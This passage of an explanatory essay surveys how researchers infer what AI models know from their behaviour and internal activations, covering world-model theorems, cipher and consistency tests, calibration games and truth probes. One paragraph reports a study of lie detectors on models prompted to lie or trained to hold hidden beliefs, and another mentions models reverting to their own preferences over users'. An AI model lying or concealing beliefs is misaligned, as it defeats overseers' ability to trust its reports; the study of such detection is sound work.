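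Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The average error was still low, and it fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Competence on average may therefore be enough in practice, at least in an environment this small.

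It is less clear that such an agent knows its environment in any richer sense. The theorem is about the agent's choices, so it would apply equally to a huge lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and history. Richens and colleagues accept that they have not shown that the agent uses a world model to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what it knows. The model they recover also describes the real environment, which the agent may not represent. To recover the agent's own beliefs, they have to assume that it has a world model and acts competently by that model's standards. The method and the error bound stay the same under that assumption.

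### Two models of the same patients

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make much stronger assumptions. They assume that an AI acts on an internal model of causes and effects, always chooses what that model predicts will be best, and correctly predicts the effects of every decision in its training environment. The observer also knows what the AI is trying to achieve and can see the results. They ask whether this is enough to predict what the AI will do when something in the environment changes.

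In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see a patient's type. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1. Under ordinary conditions A works for 40 percent of patients and B for 60 percent, so the AI prefers B. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table lists the treatments that work for each type under two models that the AI might have.

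| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Ordinary conditions, both models | Pressure fixed at 1, first model | Pressure fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B | A |
| **A works for** | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **B works for** | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The two models make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe under ordinary conditions, including how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. With the second drug, an AI with the first model would choose B and an AI with the second would choose A. However long the AI's record is, it can't show which model the AI has.

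We can see why by splitting the patients into two groups. The drug changes nothing for the 40 percent whose pressure is already 1. B works for all of them and A for half, which puts B ahead by 20 percentage points when measured across the whole population. The AI might believe anything about what happens to the other 60 percent at a pressure of 1, so this group could shift the lead by up to 60 points in either direction. The AI could then believe that B's overall lead is anywhere from −40 to +80 points.

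Bellot and colleagues prove that, in a case like this one, an observer can be sure the AI will choose B if and only if B's lead among patients the change doesn't affect is larger than the share of patients it does affect. With the same success rates, that would happen if more than two thirds of the patients already had a pressure of 1. So past behaviour is a good guide when the new conditions were already common in the old environment, but can be a very poor one when they were rare.

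If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, its past behaviour rules out no decision. Weaker assumptions about the AI also widen the range. Suppose it has learned its own notion of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90 percent of the cases where that measure indicates health. B's lead could then be as low as −64 points instead of −40. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's notion relates to the doctors' measure, the lead could be anything.

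Some beliefs can't be inferred from behaviour even when the environment stays the same. Under one definition of fairness, a decision is fair if it would have worked out equally well for the same person had they belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is consistent with an AI believing its decision is fair in this sense, so an observer could never conclude from its behaviour that it intends to be unfair.

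### Why the theorems don't conflict

All three people who wrote the second paper also worked on the first, and the two papers do not contradict each other. Richens and colleagues recover what the agent knows about the environment in which it is competent. Bellot and colleagues assume that knowledge and ask about a different environment, so the medical example starts with roughly the knowledge that the extraction recovers.

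Another difference is that only the first paper lets the researcher keep setting new goals, although both assume that the researcher knows the agent's goal. In the medical example, the researcher has only a record of how the AI pursued one goal, curing patients. If the AI could itself prescribe the blood pressure drug, then giving that drug with A or with B would be two more actions in its environment. By setting suitable goals, the researcher could recover how often each combination works.

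A researcher can learn even more by changing the environment instead of the goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that it makes a cold room colder. An agent that kept succeeding after changes like this would need to know what causes what. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that, except in rare coincidences, such an agent's choices reveal a causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its goal. The model is exact if the agent always makes the best possible choice, and approximate if its choices are nearly that good.

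Levine illustrates the method with another choice between two treatments. Suppose, for example, that A works only on patients with a certain gene and B only on patients without it. The researcher varies the share of patients who have the gene and tells the agent each share. If the agent switches from B to A when the share passes 40 percent, it must expect A to work 1.5 times as often on patients with the gene as B does on patients without it. The researcher can infer this only because they know that the agent wants to cure patients. Levine notes that nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model from behaviour without further assumptions.

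### How far language models meet the assumptions

A user can give a language model a new goal just by typing it, but the model may not adopt it. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Yamin and colleagues in which models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of following the ones the user specified.

More capable models seem to do better. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision in three forms, as a probability threshold for acting, as a statement of how bad each kind of error is, and as a bet. Acting above 33 percent, for example, is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to taking a bet at 2:1. Weaker models acted at different probabilities depending on the form, and often needed more confidence to bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared in detail,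 came closest to the instructed thresholds, and the form made little difference to its decisions. Smolin and Wilder point out that reluctance to bet might be risk aversion rather than a mistake, so the ambiguity between beliefs and preferences remains.

The theorem about world models also requires competence at long goals, which language models are gaining quickly. Levine cites measurements of the longest software tasks that AI systems complete about half the time. In 2019 these were tasks that take a skilled person seconds, and by May 2026 they were tasks that take about sixteen hours. However, completing long software tasks is different from answering the either-or questions in the proof. An agent's failure rate on those questions is also awkward to check, because it compares the agent with the best possible one. To work out what is best possible, a researcher needs the probabilities that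 the method is meant to recover.

The environment fits the theorem's assumptions less well than the agent does. Once an agent has sent an email, it can't return to the state before the email was sent, and the world outside a test changes all the time. A small simulated environment that researchers can reset fits better, but there they recover only the model's knowledge of the simulation.

The limits that Bellot and colleagues prove are harder to avoid, because developers test models in some environments and release them into others. Often nobody can say exactly how the new environment will differ, which is close to the case in which past behaviour rules nothing out. But developers train models in many environments, and Bellot and colleagues prove that accuracy in several environments gives tighter bounds than accuracy in one. I would therefore trust behavioural evidence most where researchers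 have tested the model under conditions very like the new ones.

White-box methods could help with both problems, although several explanations may also fit a network's internals equally well. Two AIs with the two medical models would behave identically until somebody prescribed the second drug, but their internals might differ detectably before then. Richens and colleagues also note that an agent may have a good world model but plan badly with it. Such an agent might fail at too many goals for their method to work, but a probe could still find what it had learned.

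## Experiments on what models answer and choose

An agent that knows its environment but plans badly will do badly on tests of what it knows. Psychologists describe such cases using a distinction from linguistics between competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, and performance, what someone does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this distinction to machines that fail in ways people don't. The machine may lack the ability, or something about the test may have prevented the machine from showing it.

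### Why a single answer proves little

Performance can overstate or understate competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails from anxiety. Psychologists who study people allow for both possibilities, but researchers who study language models mostly allow only for performance that overstates competence.

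A wrong answer is weak evidence of ignorance because a test nearly always requires other abilities besides the knowledge it is meant to measure. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the false-belief test, which checks whether someone understands that other people can hold false beliefs. A child may fail it because she doesn't understand the wording. A model not trained to follow instructions may fail because it can't answer in the required format, even though it gives the right ending of the story a higher probability than the wrong one. People also often get instructions and practice trials that models don't.

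Young children often manage a simple version of a task but fail a more complex one. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) found a similar pattern in language models, and the added demands lowered the performance of smaller models more. So when a large model passes a test and a small one fails it, part of the gap may come from how well they handle the test's extra demands.

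Correct answers can also mislead us about what a model knows. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that identified skin cancers in photographs but used the presence of a ruler as an important cue, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Changing the conditions can expose such a shortcut. In an example adapted from *Representation in large language models* (2025), someone who gets around a city by a fixed rule about right turns seems to know the way until one of the turns is blocked.

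A screenshot of one exchange with a chatbot can't show whether the model has a general ability. *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (2023) made this point when people were sharing ChatGPT's successes and mistakes, and added that they rarely said what they would count as evidence for or against such an ability.

### Ways of asking

The simplest way to find out whether a model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia is to ask it. Another way is to give the model the words "The capital of Australia is" and compare the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the next word. This second method is closer to what the model did in training, and it doesn't require the model to understand that it is answering a question.

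The same method works for grammar. A researcher can check which of two sentences the model assigns the higher probability, instead of asking it which is grammatical. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) warns that a model can fail the direct question even when its probabilities contain the information, and suggests treating the probabilities as its competence and the prompted answers as its performance. This definition is convenient, but probabilities are outputs too, and they can also be misleading. For example, a sentence may be improbable just because it contains rare words.

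Next, the researcher can reword the question and reverse it. A model that says YES to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" should say NO to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" If the question is multiple choice, swapping the options shows whether the model was choosing Canberra or just choosing A. The model from the first section that said YES to everything would fail the reversed question. This would show that its threshold for saying YES is badly placed, which researchers can sometimes fix, but not necessarily that it doesn't know the answer.

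*Measured or Real?* (2026) shows how much the details of a prompt can affect a model's score. It tested 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions, each in 32 versions that differed in wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. Two of the smallest models averaged about 61 percent. One model's score varied by 26 percentage points across the versions, mainly because of the number of examples, and the other's by 8 points, mainly because of the wording. A test with only one version could have made either model look clearly better.

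The scores of two larger models varied by only 2 to 4 points, but a model's total can stay the same while the questions it gets right change. A single version's reliability in showing which questions a model found hard was never above 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even for the largest models in the study. Combining all 32 versions raised it to at least 0.95 for four of the smaller models. Asking in several ways is therefore even more important for testing whether a model knows one particular fact than for measuring its average score.

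Multiple-choice questions also let the model guess. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested models on difficult questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. They averaged 48 percent with four options but only 23 percent when they had to produce the answer themselves. If they had known 23 percent of the answers and guessed the rest at random, they would have scored about 42 percent on the multiple-choice version, so guessing could explain most of the difference. The other 6 points might come from recognising answers they couldn't recall.

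Finally, a researcher can ask the same question again. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) gave GPT-4o a series of two-option choices in each of two experiments on made-up words, and ran each series three times. The model gave the same answer all three times on only 32 percent of the items in one experiment and 36 percent in the other, where random guessing would give 25 percent. The temperature was 0, which is supposed to make a model always pick its most probable token. The researchers used the majority answer to compare the model with people, but a two-to-one majority is very weak evidence that the model had a view.

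### A familiar cipher and an unfamiliar one

All these methods vary how the researcher asks about one piece of knowledge. Psychologists also vary the task, changing something that shouldn't matter to anyone who has the ability being tested. The best-known early example with language models used ciphers.

ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. People use it on internet forums to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. ROT12 shifts letters by 12 places instead, but hardly anyone uses it. A person who can decode ROT13 by counting back through the alphabet can also decode ROT12.

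*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could decode sentences in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It tested all 25 possible shifts, each time telling GPT-4 the shift and giving it an example. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of sentences with a shift of 1, 76 percent with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13. It got less than 3 percent right with every other shift, including 12. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are also the three most common in a large sample of web text. The difficulty of counting can't explain these results, because a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3.

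Some of the wrong answers were ordinary English. With a shift of 8, "But this time, there may also be another reason" came out as "Say what you, think and then be silent". GPT-4 also did better when the hidden sentence was a likely one, just as it was better at counting 30 letters than 29.

The same study found this effect in other tasks. GPT-4 sorted 80 percent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 percent into reverse alphabetical order, which comes up about 150 times less often in web text. With numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common in text, GPT-4 scored 80 percent on one and 82 percent on the other, which suggests that the gap for words isn't just due to reversing an order being harder.

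Models receive text as tokens, not letters, but this doesn't explain the cipher results. GPT-4 could spell 99.9 percent of a list of 1,000 single-token words, and tokenization affects both ROT13 and ROT12. Tokenization may explain failures to count letters, which *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues are more like a problem with perception than a lack of understanding.

Tom Griffiths, a Princeton psychologist who worked on the study, concluded that the model was not shifting letters, according to Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist*. That is the natural conclusion from GPT-4's immediate answers, but they don't show that it was unable to shift letters. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 again scored zero on most shifts with a plain prompt, but averaged 32 percent when the prompt made it work through the message letter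 by letter. The original study claimed only that rare tasks are harder for models than common ones.

OpenAI's o1, a later model released in 2024 and trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, narrowed the gap. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 decoded ROT12 about as well as ROT13 when the hidden sentences were likely ones. With less likely sentences, it still did better on ROT13. Even where its accuracy on the two ciphers was nearly the same, it used far more reasoning tokens on ROT12.

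Current models reason in a similar way and are much more capable, so they probably handle ROT12 well. Familiarity may still matter for harder ciphers. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a test set that labels ROT13 as easy, other shifts as medium and invented substitution ciphers as hard. These labels reflect the difficulty that the test set's makers expected, not how any model performed.

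### Right once and right every time

Even very capable models sometimes fail at simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of such tasks built at Google DeepMind. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

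*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam with 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each made up of an original prompt and three variants with different wording, objects or layout. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent of the prompts right on a single try. They averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92 percent. A model at the low end scored 19 percent, although it gave at least one right answer in nearly every family.

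A low score for consistency may reflect slips more than gaps in knowledge. Suppose two models each score 97 percent when asked every question once. The first gets the same 3 percent of questions wrong every time, while the second has a 3 percent chance of slipping on any question. If we ask every question four times and require four right answers, the first model still scores 97 percent and the second drops to about 89 percent. Yet the first model seems to lack some knowledge, while the second apparently has all of it but uses it unreliably.

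The top five models gave at least one right answer in every family, a score of 100 percent, which suggests that they had the competence for all of these tasks. However, a model can also score well on this measure by luck, since only a limited number of answers to the mug question are plausible. Of the three figures, the 86 percent is closest to expressed knowledge as the first section defined it, since that requires consistently right answers. It is also the most useful for someone deciding whether to rely on a model without checking its work.

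None of the figures shows how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Of the wrong answers, 73 percent involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. A model may know how to count and still give the wrong number of mugs because it misread the picture.

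### Checking answers against the training text

GPT-4's training text is secret, so the cipher researchers had to estimate its contents from public samples of the web. Ye and colleagues could check the training text of the three OLMo 2 models directly. In LUMOS, they wrote multiple-choice questions from passages in that text and compared frequently mentioned names with names that occurred exactly once. They also asked about events after the models' release, which the text can't cover. The models answered each question 11 times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would get 25%.

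| Model (billions of weights) | Frequent names | Names that occur once | Later events, news quiz | Later events, from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 87 | 54 | 25 | 48 |
| 13 | 88 | 61 | 32 | 53 |
| 32 | 92 | 68 | 42 | 61 |

Models do better on topics that appear often in their training data. But the largest model correctly answered 61 percent of one set of questions about events after its training data ended, so a right answer doesn't prove that the fact was in that data. The model could have ruled out implausible options or inferred the likely outcome from earlier information.

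Ye and colleagues based their main conclusions on the smaller set of later events mentioned in the first section, which excludes every question that any of the models answered correctly without seeing the options. The largest model scored 44 percent on this set, so they concluded that accuracy on unseen facts stays below half even at this size. The filter removes questions that models can answer from older knowledge, but it also favours hard questions. Without the filter, the conclusion holds for only one of the two sets.

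The study also distinguishes some failures of performance from ignorance. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the smallest model's accuracy on names that occur once from 54 to 63 percent. The examples didn't contain the answers, so the model must already have had some knowledge that the plain question didn't bring out. On later events the gain was only 2 to 5 points. The largest model gained nothing from the examples on the rare names, presumably because it could already handle the format.

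Ye and colleagues go further and argue, from figures that aren't comparable, that the smallest model encodes rare facts much better than it expresses them. They compare 84 percent for a probe with 54 percent for the model's answers, but the 84 percent is the average score the probe gave to correct answers, not the share of answers it classified correctly.

In mathematics, it matters much less whether the model has seen the exact question. The largest model solved 90 percent of the school problems that were in its training text and 88 percent of similar ones that weren't. Memorised answers can't explain this result, although the model may well have learned the general form of such problems.

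### Confidence

A model that knows the limits of its knowledge should be less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers can measure its confidence by asking it for a percentage or by using the probability it assigns to its answer. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that about 70 percent of the answers given with 70 percent confidence are right.

A model that gets 80 percent of questions right and always states 80 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. AUC measures how well confidence separates the two. In Ackerman's multiple-choice tests, the probability that models gave to their chosen answers had an AUC between 0.5 and 0.75, and was generally more informative in the better models.

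The same issue affects a result from LUMOS, in which Ye and colleagues asked the models whether their own answers were correct. The largest model judged correctly 84 percent of the time on questions from academic texts in its training data, but only about 54 percent of the time on questions about the filtered later events. They conclude that models' ability to judge their own answers collapses outside the training text.

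But 83 percent of the model's answers to the academic questions were right, so it could have scored 83 percent by approving every answer. Its verdicts on those questions show almost no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the unfiltered news quiz, the model scored 67 percent, when it would have scored 42 percent by approving every answer and 58 percent by rejecting every answer. If anything, it judged its own answers better on the unfamiliar news material. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for the balance of right and wrong answers.

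### Two games adapted from animal research

A model that states its confidence may just be imitating human writing. Ackerman avoids this problem by borrowing from research on animals, which can't report their confidence in words. Researchers give an animal a perceptual or memory task and let it skip trials. If it mostly skips the trials it would have failed, it may be responding to its own uncertainty.

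In the Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of difficult science or general-knowledge questions as a baseline. It then sees the record of a practice round, including how often a fictional teammate was right. For each of the original questions, it can then answer or pass the question to the teammate, with the goal of getting the team as many right answers as possible. A model that can use its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it got wrong at baseline.

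A model might also pass on questions that would look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for subject, question length, human difficulty ratings where they existed, and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The result is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after removing the effect of the control variables.

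Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the partial correlation between being right at baseline and choosing to answer was never above 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 would account for about 9 percent of the variation in choices that the controls left unexplained. Many of the correlations were statistically significant, and newer models generally did better, but few models showed the effect on all four sets.

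This could underestimate the models, because a model that is confidently wrong should choose to answer. Ackerman also measured how widely each model spread its probability across the options at baseline, a more direct sign of uncertainty. The partial correlation between this spread and the choice to pass reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

Some models hardly ever passed a question to their teammate, even when the teammate had a perfect record. When models answered a question themselves, they changed their baseline answer almost 30 percent of the time. They also relied on misleading cues. For example, they passed questions with numerical answers to the teammate, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the teammate well enough for the team to beat both of its members, by 5 points on science questions and 9 on factual ones.

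The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answers. The researcher shows the model a question from the baseline test, tells it that its earlier answer was wrong without revealing that answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

Models change some answers whenever the prompt changes, so in a control condition the message said that the earlier answer had been lost in transmission. If a model changes 20 percent of its answers after this neutral message and 60 percent after a message saying those answers were wrong, it has achieved half of the possible increase from 20 to 100 percent. The best models achieved about half, and most models achieved less.

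A model could also change more answers by picking at random, choosing implausible options or becoming more erratic. Random picks would lower its accuracy to chance, implausible picks would rarely match its second choice at baseline, and erratic behaviour would spread its probabilities more widely. Ackerman could check for all three in the models whose probabilities were available. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini did better than in the neutral condition on both sets of questions in ways that none of these explanations fitted.

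Even these three models may not be predicting their own answers. Being told that the answer was wrong might just make a model's leading option less attractive, so that it picks its second choice whenever the two are close. This simpler explanation would also fit Ackerman's finding that, in every case, models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. A model that could reliably predict its answers should instead find the confident ones easiest to avoid. Other researchers have asked models directly to predict their own behaviour, which raises different problems.

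### What behaviour leaves undecided

Behavioural experiments are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't, because a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, and researchers can't try every prompt. GPT-4, for example, failed with unfamiliar ciphers but did better when someone prompted it differently.

A model might do well at the Delegate Game because it detects its uncertainty about each question, or because training taught it which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Ackerman thinks the second explanation is unlikely to fully explain the results, since models from several developers succeeded, including on obscure facts that nobody would have trained them to assess. But both explanations predict much the same choices, and Ackerman suggests looking for the confidence signal in the activations.

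Even with access to the training text, researchers can't tell from a model's answers why it fails on a fact that appeared there once. The model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it in a form that none of their questions brought out, and they can't rule out either explanation unless they find a question that does.

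## Experiments that read knowledge from internal activations

A model may have stored a fact that no question gets it to state. Researchers with access to its weights can look for the fact in its activations, usually by training a probe. Researchers have used probes to decode a lot of information that models don't express, but probes also give false positives, some of them glaring.

### How a probe works

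Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They collect statements whose truth they already know, run each one through the model, and record the activation, h, at one layer, often at the last token. The probe has a weight for each number in h, written together as w, and one further number, b. It computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

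The product w·h is the sum of the numbers in the activation, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function σ converts this sum to a value p between 0 and 1, which researchers treat as the probability that the statement is true.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses only two, and a probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. If "Paris is in France" produces the activation (1.5, 0.5), the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is 0.82. If "Paris is in Spain" produces (0.2, 0.9), the total is −1.5 and p is 0.18.

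Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The language model doesn't change. Some researchers skip the training and subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Both methods give a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it each activation lies.

A probe with thousands of weights, trained on a few hundred statements, can fit them by chance, so researchers test it on statements it wasn't trained on. The test is harder if these also differ from the training statements in topic or structure. Researchers usually train a probe for every layer and report the best one, which inflates the result if they choose the layer using the test statements.

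### The first truth probes

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) review the early attempts in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements such as "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation, and got impressive accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. A probe that detected whether the words in a sentence usually go together would fail in much the same way.

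Collin Burns and colleagues had searched without labels for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, as truth requires. This method was fragile too, because many other properties meet the same requirement. For example, if most Westerners believe a statement, they presumably disbelieve its negation. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then looked for directions that would still separate true statements from false ones when the statements were negated. They found that the best direction could differ even between affirmative and negated statements about the same cities.

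Probes have improved since then, but not enough to settle what a model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. When a prompt gave the models a reason to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On 13 models that Cooney had trained to hold hidden beliefs, the two probes and a third detector, based on output probabilities, did much worse. The fourth detector, which read the models' written reasoning, still reached 82 percent balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

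### Facts that models encode but don't express

A probe that classifies statements one at a time may detect only that the model is unsure. Someone can be fairly certain that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares different answers to the same question. It pairs each right answer with each wrong one and defines the model's knowledge of a fact, K, as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. This is close to an AUC computed separately for each question.

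K depends on which score is used. Gekhman and colleagues tried three scores based on the model's outputs, including the probability that the model writes an answer and the probability that it calls the answer correct when asked, and an internal score from a linear probe. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher K than every output score.

One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table gives the scores for six answers from the model Gemma 2 9B.

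| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

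The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones. But it scores all six below 0.5, so someone using 0.5 as the cutoff for accepting individual answers would have rejected them all.

Gekhman and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if the model hadn't produced it. The probe outperformed the best output score for every model and every kind of question, by a relative 40 percent on average. A 40 percent gap would mean, for example, that the probe ordered 70 percent of the pairs correctly where the output score ordered 50 percent. The gap averaged 57 percent for Gemma but 14 percent for Llama.

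For 9 percent of the questions, the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Luck probably doesn't explain this for the questions about spouses, because the models gave over 200 different answers to each on average. A probe that only detected which answers the model was likely to write probably wouldn't rank these answers first either.

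The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the output scores involved no training. A classifier trained on the output scores might have closed part of the gap. Under the definition, the probe must also beat every possible output score, and nobody can try them all.

The practical gain was small. Models got 21.2 percent of the questions right when they answered normally, and 23.7 percent when the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples. When the researchers added the right answer to lists that lacked it, accuracy rose to 32 percent.

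### The model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues found a case in which most of the apparently hidden knowledge was in the model's outputs. They gave 600 logical arguments, built from 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas, to Qwen3-0.6B, the 0.6-billion-parameter model from the first section that answers YES to everything, and asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises. They presented each argument twice, once with its real conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single change in meaning. For example, a conclusion that the application builds and the module counts as tested might become one that the module builds and the application counts as tested.

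The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time. When the researchers reversed the question, it still mostly answered YES and was right only 38 percent of the time.

A probe trained on 29 of the logical structures and tested on the thirtieth, with each structure held out in turn, reached an AUC of 0.964 and classified 90 percent of the conclusions correctly. Counting the words a conclusion shared with its premises gave an AUC of 0.759. The signal was weak in the first layers and grew through the middle of the network, which suggests that the model computed it instead of copying it from the text.

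Part of the signal was plausibility, since a false conclusion can sound odd by itself. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817. But when the false conclusion used the same words as the true one with the roles swapped, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The model must have compared at least some of the conclusions with their premises.

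The logit of YES minus the logit of NO had an AUC of 0.887, without a probe or any training. The difference was always above zero, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above it, so the model always answered YES. Six invented scores show how the AUC can be high even when every answer is YES.

| Does the conclusion follow? | Logit of YES minus logit of NO | Answer with cutoff at 0 | Answer with cutoff at 2.5 |
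|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4.1 | YES | YES |
| Yes | 3.6 | YES | YES |
| Yes | 2.8 | YES | YES |
| No | 3.0 | YES (wrong) | YES (wrong) |
| No | 2.1 | YES (wrong) | NO |
| No | 1.7 | YES (wrong) | NO |

Eight of the nine pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.89 wherever we put the cutoff. But moving the cutoff from 0 to 2.5 raises accuracy from three out of six to five out of six.

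In the real data, a cutoff of about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent on logical structures that the researchers hadn't used to choose the cutoff. They got the same result without labels by setting the cutoff at the median score, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt also raised accuracy to 81 percent. The examples changed the order of the scores relatively little, but centred them almost exactly on zero.

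The position of the scores also explained why accuracy depended so much on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order. Accuracy fell as the average score moved further from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the AUC changed much less.

Larger models had better-placed scores, but one of them had a different problem.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
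|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with an adjusted cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the logit difference | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's written answers were less accurate than the mid-sized model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO, but its logits were just as informative.

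The smallest model already answered YES almost every time before it had any training on human preferences. That training therefore did not cause the gap here between the model's answers and what it represents, although the first section gave a reason to suspect that such training creates one.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues compare a model's logits with a probe to distinguish three problems the model may have when its answers carry no information.

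| Diagnosis | AUC of the logit difference | AUC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A different cutoff, or a prompt that moves the scores |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Low | About as low | Nothing that relies on reading the model's current state |

The model that always answers YES is mainly miscalibrated. The probe outperforms the logits by a real but small margin of 0.076, which shrinks to 0.008 in the largest model.

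They tried the same comparison on a task with no clues in the wording. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to judge whether it ends up at a given point. The wrong points are the right answers for other paths, so beating chance requires following the path. The small model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the AUC was 0.54 for the logits and 0.58 for the probe, both close to the chance level of 0.5. On paths of two or three steps, it was 0.59 for the logits and 0.70 for the probe, which is closer to concealment. Calling knowledge "absent" means only that a linear probe detects nothing more, and a different kind of probe might still succeed.

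Another problem, not shown in the table, appeared when the researchers used the letters A and B instead of words for the two verdicts. With one order of the options, the AUC of the 4-billion-parameter model's logits fell to 0.03. The logits ranked the cases almost perfectly but in reverse, so changing the cutoff could not fix the problem.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the logits. This doesn't explain the 40 percent gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured. K compares the scores of answers to the same question, so adding the same amount to every score wouldn't change K, and one of Gekhman and colleagues' output scores was already much like the YES-minus-NO difference. The tasks were also very different, since the small model had everything it needed in the prompt, whereas the questions about record labels required recalling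 obscure facts.

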